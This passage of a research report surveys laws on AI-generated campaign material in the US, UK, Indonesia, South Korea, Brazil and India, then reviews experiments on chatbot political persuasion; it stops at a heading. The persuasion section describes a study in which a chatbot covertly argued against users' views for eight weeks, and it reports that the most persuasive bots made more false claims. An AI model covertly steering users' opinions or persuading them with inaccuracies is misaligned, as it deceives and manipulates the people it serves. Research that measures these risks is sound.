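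British rules on targeting are looser than the EU's. In its guidance on political campaigning, the data protection regulator expects parties to tell people how they profile them and to have a legal basis for it, which need not be consent. Registered parties may use data on political opinions without consent, within limits. Emails and texts to individuals generally require consent. A party that had been open about its profiling could therefore send forty versions of a leaflet to forty groups of voters by post, but it would generally need their consent to email them.

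The Electoral Commission, which oversees party finance and imprints, has no power over the content of campaign material, and the advertising industry's code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. Broadcasters may not carry paid political advertising. A false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct can be a crime, which the police and the courts handle, but that law does not cover accurate messages designed to frighten.

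## What can US law restrict when a political message is true?

American campaigns have more legal freedom than European ones. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts apply it most strictly to laws on political speech. A state would almost certainly lose in court if it banned the frightening hospital script or the forty property-tax messages because of their content. State laws on AI in elections are narrower, mostly covering fabricated pictures and recordings of real people, but federal courts have still blocked several of them.

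### Why true political speech is so hard to restrict

Courts call a law content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Such a law normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of doing so.

The First Amendment gives even lies some protection. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Court held that a statement does not lose protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. The government can still punish defamation and fraud, which normally involve a specific harm to someone or a material benefit to the speaker.

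Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to election lies. In Grimmett v. Freeman (2023), a federal appeals court found a North Carolina law against "derogatory reports" about candidates probably unconstitutional, partly because prosecutors could have used it against true statements. A campaign that uses only accurate figures is in a stronger position than Alvarez was, because the state can't point to any falsehood.

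An appeal to fear doesn't weaken the legal protection of a true political message. In Cohen v. California (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had been in a courthouse wearing a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the military draft. It reasoned that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their information, and that the Constitution protects both.

In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. The Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what individual doctors prescribed to tailor their sales pitches, unless the doctor consented. The law regulated marketing, which usually gets less protection than political speech. OpenAI's main reason for restricting campaign work, that its models are becoming more persuasive, would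 therefore be a poor defence for a statute.

Courts have upheld a few limits on truthful campaigning. In Burson v. Freeman (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning, truthful or not, within 100 feet of a polling place. Four justices accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting voters from "confusion and undue influence". A legislature could cite that phrase to defend restrictions on manipulation, but the ban covered a small area and was justified by a long history of intimidation at the polls. In 2018, the Court rejected Minnesota's ban on "political" clothing, even though it applied only inside polling places, because the state had no workable standard for what counted as political.

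A ban on manipulative advertisements would apply everywhere, and the meaning of "manipulative" is more disputed. To defend the ban, a state would need a definition of the word that speakers could apply in advance, evidence of a harm beyond changed votes, and proof that labels, rebuttals and existing laws would not be enough.

### What "materially deceptive" means

By March 2026, 28 states had legislated on AI in political advertisements, and their definitions vary. California's AB 2839 applied the term "materially deceptive" to audio or visual media intentionally created or altered digitally so that they "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It banned such media if they showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered some fakes of election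 officials and voting equipment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), which includes the definition.

The Request B poster, with its invented cheering crowd, would have been legal under AB 2839. The court noted that the law did not punish content that helps a candidate, even if it was deceptive. The law separately allowed candidates to share fakes of themselves with a disclaimer.

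Hawaii's Act 191 was broader. It covered digitally made advertisements that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe someone had said or done something they had not, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act applied only if the person distributing the advertisement was reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". A photorealistic version of Request B could meet this test even with the candidate's consent, because the campaign hopes the poster will win votes.

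The campaign could avoid liability in Hawaii by adding a disclaimer, but the lettering had to be at least as large as the largest text in the image. If a poster's largest text was the candidate's name, the disclaimer would have to be as large as the name. The law generally exempted developers of the technology, so it gave a generator's maker little reason to refuse the request.

The table applies four state laws to a photorealistic Request B poster with no label.

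| Law | Does it cover the unlabelled poster? | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | No, it leaves flattering images of candidates alone | Blocked permanently for the plaintiffs in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Probably, if viewers would believe the scene | Blocked permanently in January 2026 |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | No, because the candidate consented | In force, with challenges pending |
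| Montana, 2025 law | Only if the campaign meant to deceive voters | Blocked for the plaintiffs in September 2026 |

None of these laws would cover the hospital script, which fabricates nothing, or tailored messages that do not contain a fake.

### California's two laws

California's AB 2655 would have required social media companies to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) is based on that conflict, so Mendez did not have to decide whether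 the law violated free speech. Section 230 might not protect the maker of a generator in the same way, because the generator produces the content itself.

AB 2839 mainly targeted people who made or shared the media. Christopher Kohls, who publishes as "Mr Reagan", challenged it over a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Judge Mendez suspended the law in October 2024 and ruled against it permanently on 29 August 2025. His order protects only Kohls and the other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

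Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the law punished media merely likely to cause harm and let almost anyone who received it sue. Existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already gave victims a remedy.

California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. Mendez decided that California had not shown such alternatives would fail. He suggested that a law might survive if it covered only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually intimidates or coerces voters. Such a law would not cover the accurate report of long queues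 sent only to the other side's districts, unless the report intimidated people.

The judge who reviewed AB 2839 held that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and spared those that helped. A state could respond by restricting flattering fakes too, but the law would then restrict more speech and be harder to defend as narrow. Hawaii's law had this wider scope, and Judge Shanlyn Park still found that it discriminated by content and speaker, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

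Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. He imagined a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so no speaker could know in advance whether it would harm her prospects. A ban on messages that have an improper emotional effect would be vague for the same reason, since voters react differently to the same advertisement.

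The labelling rule did not save the law either. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that requiring one "would kill the joke". California compared it to the disclosures that campaign finance law requires, which courts review less strictly, but he rejected the comparison. The Supreme Court upheld rules on identifying an advertisement's sponsor in Citizens United v. FEC (2010), so rules that tell voters who paid for a message have firmer support in US law than rules that tell them AI made it.

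### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election within 90 days before the vote, without the consent of the person shown. The deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. A convicted state or local candidate forfeits their nomination or office.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. A federal appeals court ruled against both in February 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). Kohls had labelled the video as parody, so it was not a deepfake under the statute and he faced no threat of prosecution. Franson did face one, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. The court left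 the constitutional question open, but it read the statute as not covering obvious or clearly labelled fantasy.

The state submitted a declaration from the communication researcher Jeff Hancock to show that rebuttals cannot counteract deepfakes. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the declaration contained citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded it.

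X Corp., which owns the social network X, has separately challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. A judge dismissed its Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to sway an election, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss X's amended challenge, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

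The Montana case is closer to content that is not false. A political committee sent voters AI-generated pictures criticising legislators' voting records. One showed a candidate who had backed legislation to raise fuel taxes pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Nobody would mistake that picture for a photograph of a real event. Others showed candidates holding pride flags, which a voter could more easily believe. Candidates and their allies filed complaints under a 2025 law that requires a disclaimer on AI-generated advertisements meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters.

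The committee's lawyers said Montana's election regulator decided just before an August 2026 court hearing that the mailers were protected satire. On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters nevertheless barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its coordinator, Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that she found they had good reason to fear enforcement, partly because of the earlier complaints. The order came seven weeks before the midterms and left the law in place for everyone else.

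New Mexico's law also faces a court challenge. In August, The Babylon Bee (2026) asked a federal judge to block the law's disclaimer rule, after posting an AI-assisted parody of a travel advertisement without the required label.

### Federal regulators and Congress

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to regulate deceptive AI advertisements. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, against starting to write new rules, and voted 5 to 1 to issue an interpretive rule on an existing ban instead. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports both decisions, and AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* gives the vote counts.

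Under the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, candidates and their staff may not pretend to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and no one may raise money by falsely claiming to represent a candidate or party. The FEC interprets the ban as applying whatever technology the impostor uses. This interpretation creates no new duties, and the ban doesn't cover a campaign that signs its own advertisements.

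In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, proposed a rule that would cover political advertisements whether or not they were deceptive. According to the law firm Pillsbury, radio and television stations would have to ask political advertisers whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content, announce any such content on air, and record it in a public file. A truthful advertisement about the hospital would need the announcement if its image of the waiting room was AI-generated. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to put the proposal out for public comment.

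Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenters, now chairs the FCC. In his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he called the proposal a last-minute control on political speech that echoed a Democratic Party initiative. As of September 2026, no federal rule required sponsors to disclose their use of AI. Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr announced in December 2025 that the FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, rather than for advertisements, that would override conflicting state rules.

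In February 2024 the FCC decided that AI voices count as artificial voices under the federal law on robocalls, so a campaign generally needs consent before using one to call mobile phones. The rule restricts how a message is delivered, so it applies even when the message is true.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), introduced in Congress in 2025, would ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates. It covers the same kind of content as the state laws, so a frightening script based on accurate figures would remain legal.

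### The gap on microtargeting

The United States has no general federal privacy law that would require campaigns to get explicit consent before using personal data to target online political advertisements, as European campaigns generally must. Federal privacy statutes cover particular fields, such as medical and financial records, and the federal anti-spam law covers only commercial email. State privacy laws mostly regulate businesses, so they do not cover many campaigns. A campaign can usually divide a lawfully obtained voter file into forty groups and email each group its own version of the property-tax message.

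Congress or a state could try to close the gap, but the Vermont case shows the danger of singling out one use of data. A law that barred only political campaigns from using personal data would directly burden political speech. The Supreme Court suggested in the Vermont case that a broader confidentiality law with few exceptions would be easier to defend. Jake Snow, a lawyer quoted in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, likewise argues that strong privacy laws have "a clear path to satisfy the First Amendment". A general limit on selling sensitive data would make fine-grained targeting harder without requiring anyone to judge the messages.

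### Why a company may refuse what the state cannot ban

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. OpenAI can refuse to write the forty versions, and Midjourney can refuse to make any campaign poster, even though a law imposing the same restrictions would probably be struck down. A campaign generally has no free-speech claim against either company for refusing.

An AI company's refusal to generate a political message may itself be protected expression. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses what appears in its main feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a balance it prefers. The company could argue that declining to compose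 a message is at least as expressive as declining to display one.

Courts have not settled whether that argument works for generators. In a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts decide that it is not, a company would have a weaker constitutional defence against a law requiring it to serve all campaigns equally.

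Officials may not coerce a company into suppressing speech that the officials could not ban themselves, as the Supreme Court confirmed in NRA v. Vullo (2024). A company's own freedom to refuse also has limits. Some local laws, such as the District of Columbia's, forbid businesses to discriminate by political affiliation, which could matter if a generator helped one party and refused the other. Television and radio stations have much less discretion than AI companies, because federal law forbids them to censor an advertisement by a legally qualified candidate. If the candidate in Request A buys airtime and appears in the hospital video, the station has to broadcast it as delivered, however frightening it is.

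## Which countries restrict synthetic campaign images even when they mislead no one?

Most US deepfake laws apply only to fakes that viewers would take for real. Indonesia, South Korea, Brazil and India also regulate some AI-made campaign images that deceive nobody. Indonesia limits how far a campaign may retouch images of its candidate. South Korea bans realistic AI material in the 90 days before a vote, Brazil bans realistic synthetic audio and video of people, and India requires a large label. These rules mainly concern pictures, sound and video, so they do not affect the hospital script in Request A or the property-tax messages in Request C as long as those remain text.

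### Indonesia limits retouching

Prabowo Subianto won Indonesia's presidential election in the first round in February 2024, after campaigning as a chubby-cheeked cartoon that his team had made with an image generator. Indonesians called the look *gemoy*, slang for cute. Prabowo was a 72-year-old former general whom the army had discharged in 1998 after his troops abducted democracy activists. The cartoon contained no claim about that record and nobody could mistake it for a photograph, but it presented him as a harmless grandfather.

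Indonesian law defines campaigning partly as presenting a candidate's "self-image". Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer acting as an ordinary voter, brought a case about candidates' pictures to the country's Constitutional Court. On 2 January 2025 the court ruled that the pictures must be "original and most recent" and not "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI, according to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025).

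The judges observed that some candidates display pictures that no longer match how they look. Borrowing the marketing term "brand equity", they reasoned that heavy editing can make voters like a candidate more, rate her quality higher and feel more loyal to her, so that they may vote against their true preferences. The judges concluded that such pictures violate the constitution's guarantees of honest elections and a right to information. They treated extremely flattering pictures as a kind of false information, even when a poster makes no explicit claim about the candidate's looks.

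Campaigns may still make modest corrections, but the verdict sets no threshold for what counts as "excessive". It also covers only AI, although Gugum had complained about digital manipulation in general, so manual retouching seems to fall outside it. Gugum had also asked the court to cover manipulated voices, or at least to require a readable notice on altered material. The court left those requests to the legislature.

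It is unclear whether Prabowo's cartoon would now be illegal. A literal reading of the ruling would bar it, because a cartoon is not an "original" photograph. But Gugum's complaint concerned manipulated images presented as authentic, and a cartoon isn't presented as authentic. An expert quoted by Antara, the state news agency, welcomed the ruling as an alternative to *gemoy* AI models on banners and social media. The expert also recalled that in 2019 and 2024 people had protested or brought complaints because a candidate looked too pretty on the ballot paper.

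### South Korea bans by date

In the 90 days before an election, Article 82-8 of South Korea's election law forbids anyone to make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality" (quoted in Open Net Korea, 2025). Outside that period, campaigns may use such material if they label it. Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* describes this as a compromise between lawmakers who had disagreed sharply over how much of the technology to allow. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2023, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

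South Korea's ban covers a candidate's own avatar. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* gives the example of a synthetic Yoon Seok-yeol that his own campaign used in the 2022 presidential race. The avatar would be illegal in the final 90 days before an election, even though Yoon had agreed to it and its name made clear that it was AI.

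The wording also covers more than pictures of candidates. A campaign that generated a lifelike version of the burglary video would break the ban even though the crime figure is accurate. A party that could afford a film crew could shoot the same scene in a real house and show it legally. The ban therefore restricts poorer campaigns more, because a generator may be their only way to make such a video.

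South Korea's National Election Commission filed its first complaint under the law on 29 May 2025, during a presidential race. It accused three people, including YouTubers, over fabricated pictures of the candidates, some in prison uniforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. In December 2025 the commission announced fines of 5 million won (about $3,400) each on two people in a small city. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls this the first enforcement case.

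The prison uniforms show how the ban endangers satire. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians behind bars, and viewers understand these drawings as accusations or jokes. A photorealistic version might fool someone who scrolls past it. The commission told internet companies that even a slight possibility of misunderstanding makes a deepfake video illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025.

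A dispute before the local elections of 3 June 2026 concerned a much milder picture. The news report *Deepfakes, real votes* describes a photo, posted on 13 May, of a man seen from behind in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He resembled Cho Kuk, one of the party's candidates. The photo was illegal if it was a sufficiently realistic AI image posted to win votes, even though it suggested only that a politician had been shopping. Officials told the reporters that such material spreads quickly, often in closed online spaces, where they struggle to enforce the law.

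### Brazil bans by type

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. Its main AI rules date from *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024). Under Article 9-B, a campaign that uses synthetic media must state prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology it used. The notice must appear at the start of audio clips, as a watermark on still images, and on every printed page that contains AI material.

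Brazil does not require campaigns to label logos, adjustments that improve picture or sound quality, or customary montages that place candidates and supporters in one photograph. The montage exemption might cover a picture of the candidate with real supporters, but probably not the invented crowd in Request B. According to training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, the exemptions do not cover edits that make a candidate look younger or more beautiful. The slides are not law, but if their interpretation is correct, Brazil requires a label for the kind of flattering edits that Indonesia forbids when they are excessive.

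Article 9-C bans synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidate, "even with authorization". Candidates can lose their registration or office over a violation. Campaign chatbots and avatars are legal if labelled, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person, so the phone line that answered in Vincent Orange's voice in Washington would be illegal in Brazil.

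The court tightened these rules in March 2026. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans new synthetic content, even if labelled, that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The judge who drafted the revision wanted to exclude "unwanted surprises" at the most critical point of the election. When it is technically difficult to prove that content is fake, a judge may now require the person responsible for it to show how they used AI and that the information is true.

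Another addition bars companies that offer AI systems from letting them rank or recommend candidates, express a preference or favour anyone politically "directly or indirectly", even when a user asks. This probably doesn't stop a chatbot from drafting a persuasive speech for a candidate, though a literal reading might. The labelling rules are written for campaigns that use generators, and the drafting judge described the aim as keeping algorithms out of the voter's decision.

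Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has moved between a strict and a narrower reading of the deepfake ban. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. He argued that the video was crude and obviously humorous and could fool no one. On 8 May 2026 the judges unanimously upheld a fine of 15,000 reais. Their judgment, TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), holds that the ban is "objective" and requires no proof that a video could mislead voters.

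The court adopted the narrower reading on 1 September, a month before the presidential election. At a party convention in July, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro had shown an AI-generated version of his imprisoned father, former President Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing his campaign. The court voted 4–3 not to punish him, because it regarded the video as part of a private event before his official candidacy, AP (2026) reported. In a separate 5–2 vote, it defined a deepfake as synthetic content with a degree of realism. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that the content must be realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording.

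Leitão's defence might have succeeded under this definition if his video was as crude as he claimed. But the ban still goes beyond deception, because the resolution contains no exception for a labelled, lifelike video that has the subject's consent. The definition applied to advertising for the first round on 4 October, and Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 cases.

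Satire without a label remains risky in Brazil. In a 2026 case about an AI football video that mocked Flávio Bolsonaro, the TSE reasoned that when images of public figures are realistic and unlabelled, the issue becomes compulsory transparency rather than protected political criticism. Researchers found 403 Brazilian court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, and the number rose by 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026).

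The election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes object in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar content inconsistently. Generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video, so the old division between deepfakes and other AI content no longer works well. The rules are also inconsistent across formats. A realistic still image of the candidate on a stage needs a label, while a three-second video of the same scene is illegal.

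Experts cited by The Rio Times (2026) also see gaps in the rules on AI developers, private messaging and penalties. The messaging gap is deliberate, since the court exempts messages that people send consensually in private or in restricted groups. The criticism about developers is only partly fair, because the 2026 revision binds companies that offer chatbots.

### India requires a label

The Election Commission of India permits synthetic campaign media but requires parties to label it. Before the Bihar state election in 2025, it told parties that every AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio clip or video must carry a label such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". The label must cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. This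 requirement covers obvious cartoons as well as convincing fakes. The Commission prohibits outright only unlawful content that misrepresents someone without consent in a way likely to deceive voters.

The Election Commission of India issued the labelling instruction under its constitutional power over elections, building on advisories from May 2024 and January 2025, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns*. Deccan Herald reports that parties must also remove manipulated content from their official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report. The commission later issued the same labelling rule for the Tamil Nadu assembly election, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*.

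A label restricts speech less than a ban because the campaign can still publish the image. But a label that fills a tenth of the screen is intrusive, and it may spoil a joke. Unlike Brazil's rule, the wording quoted in newspapers does not exempt small corrections. A party that used AI to brighten a genuine photograph would need the same label as one that invented a crowd, so voters could not tell from the label whether the change was important. The instruction also applies only to parties, candidates and their representatives, so it would not have stopped ordinary users from passing off an AI-generated crowd as the opposition's rally in Delhi.

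### The same poster in four countries

The table shows how the rules apply to a photorealistic version of Request B. The candidate has consented and the picture is clearly labeled as AI-made, so nobody is deceived.

| Country | Approach | May the campaign publish the labelled poster? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Limits retouching | Probably not, if AI generated the candidate's likeness |
| South Korea | Bans by date | Not in the 90 days before the vote |
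| Brazil | Bans by type | Yes, except around voting day, but not as a video |
| India | Requires a label | Yes, if the label covers 10% of the picture |

South Korea's 90-day ban is the easiest to apply in one respect, because it is clear when the ban is in force. It is also the bluntest, since it removes an inexpensive tool during the weeks when voters pay most attention. Brazil's 72-hour blackout restricts campaigns much less and has a clearer purpose, because opponents have little time to answer a fake that appears just before the vote. That reason justifies a short ban on convincing fakes better than a ban on labelled ones.

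Of the four countries, only Indonesia restricts images because they flatter the candidate, and its rule is the hardest to apply consistently. Two candidates could look equally youthful on their posters, one because of an expensive photographer and a make-up artist, the other because of an AI filter on a phone. Only the second would risk breaking the rule, although voters would learn no more about the first candidate's real face than about the second's.

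## How much does AI-written persuasion move voters?

In paid online surveys, a short conversation with a chatbot moves political attitudes by 2 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, usually more than a campaign advertisement or a human persuader does. Most of the effect fades within months. In the one long field experiment, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks moved opinion by about a point. In the largest experiment, the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and more of their claims were wrong, which suggests that the factual part of a campaign message is not always harmless.

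### Policy issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, opinion moved by 8.3 points.

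Campaigns mostly request one-way text, such as the forty property-tax messages in Request C. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of chatting. In the version of their paper accepted by *Science*, these messages had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points, about three points less than a conversation with the same models. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found that AI-written messages changed minds, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

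The advantage of conversation is less certain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Levers* sample was large enough to detect a three-point gap reliably, so its finding that conversation persuades more probably deserves more weight. If that finding is right, OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots covers a more persuasive format than its ban on bulk emails does.

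### Candidates in real elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved 3.9 points towards her, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports. (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives the two figures the other way round.)

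AI-written persuasion had an effect of about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. The effect was smaller in the US, and one plausible reason is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump. A weaker effect was still detectable in the US a month later.

The bots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Argyle, who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that a bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not what they think of their own candidate. A Trump supporter who comes to dislike Harris slightly less will normally still vote for Trump.

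### Chatbots against advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising on the question of whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. A 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same case raised it by 13.5 points.

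A second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker evidence because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The resulting figures were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement.

The chatbot also had much more time to make its case, typically writing about 600 words over seven turns, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. The experiment therefore shows which format persuades a captive audience more, but not that AI is more persuasive per word.

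These effects look twice as large as those in the Levers study mainly because the two teams measured different things. Chen, Kalla and Le measured the share of people who supported the policy at all. Someone who goes from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a new supporter on that measure, but might move only 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

In a second round, with newer models and no advertisement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. A Claude model had also come first in the earlier round. Anthropic, whose models persuaded best in these tests, now has looser campaign rules than OpenAI. All of these models have successors, which may rank differently.

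### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm.

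Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. They scored 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

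The team also measured behavior by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

These effects had mostly faded months later. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When the charity participants received a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

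### Eight weeks of covert steering

In all of these experiments, people had a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

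Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points, close to the result in the immigration test.

This does not show that hidden arguments are weak in themselves, because the covert bot could argue only when its subject came up. Few chatbot conversations touch on politics, and any one economic policy must come up much less often. A bot that raised the subject itself could try to persuade users more often, which would also give them more chances to notice.

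| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Levers | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 8.3 points, or 10.6 with a fact-heavy prompt | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | About 2,300 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Ratings before the chat | 2 to 4 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | Weaker but detectable after a month (US) |
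| Chen and colleagues, advertisements | 19,145 | Unrelated video or blank page, and a human advertisement | 20.3 points, against 13.5 for the advertisement (immigration) | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | 6,923 | Non-political chat, and human persuaders | About 13 points, against 5 to 10 for humans | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Velez and colleagues, covert steering | 3,160 | Unmodified chatbot | 21 points for one open conversation | 1 point from eight covert weeks |

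### Which methods worked

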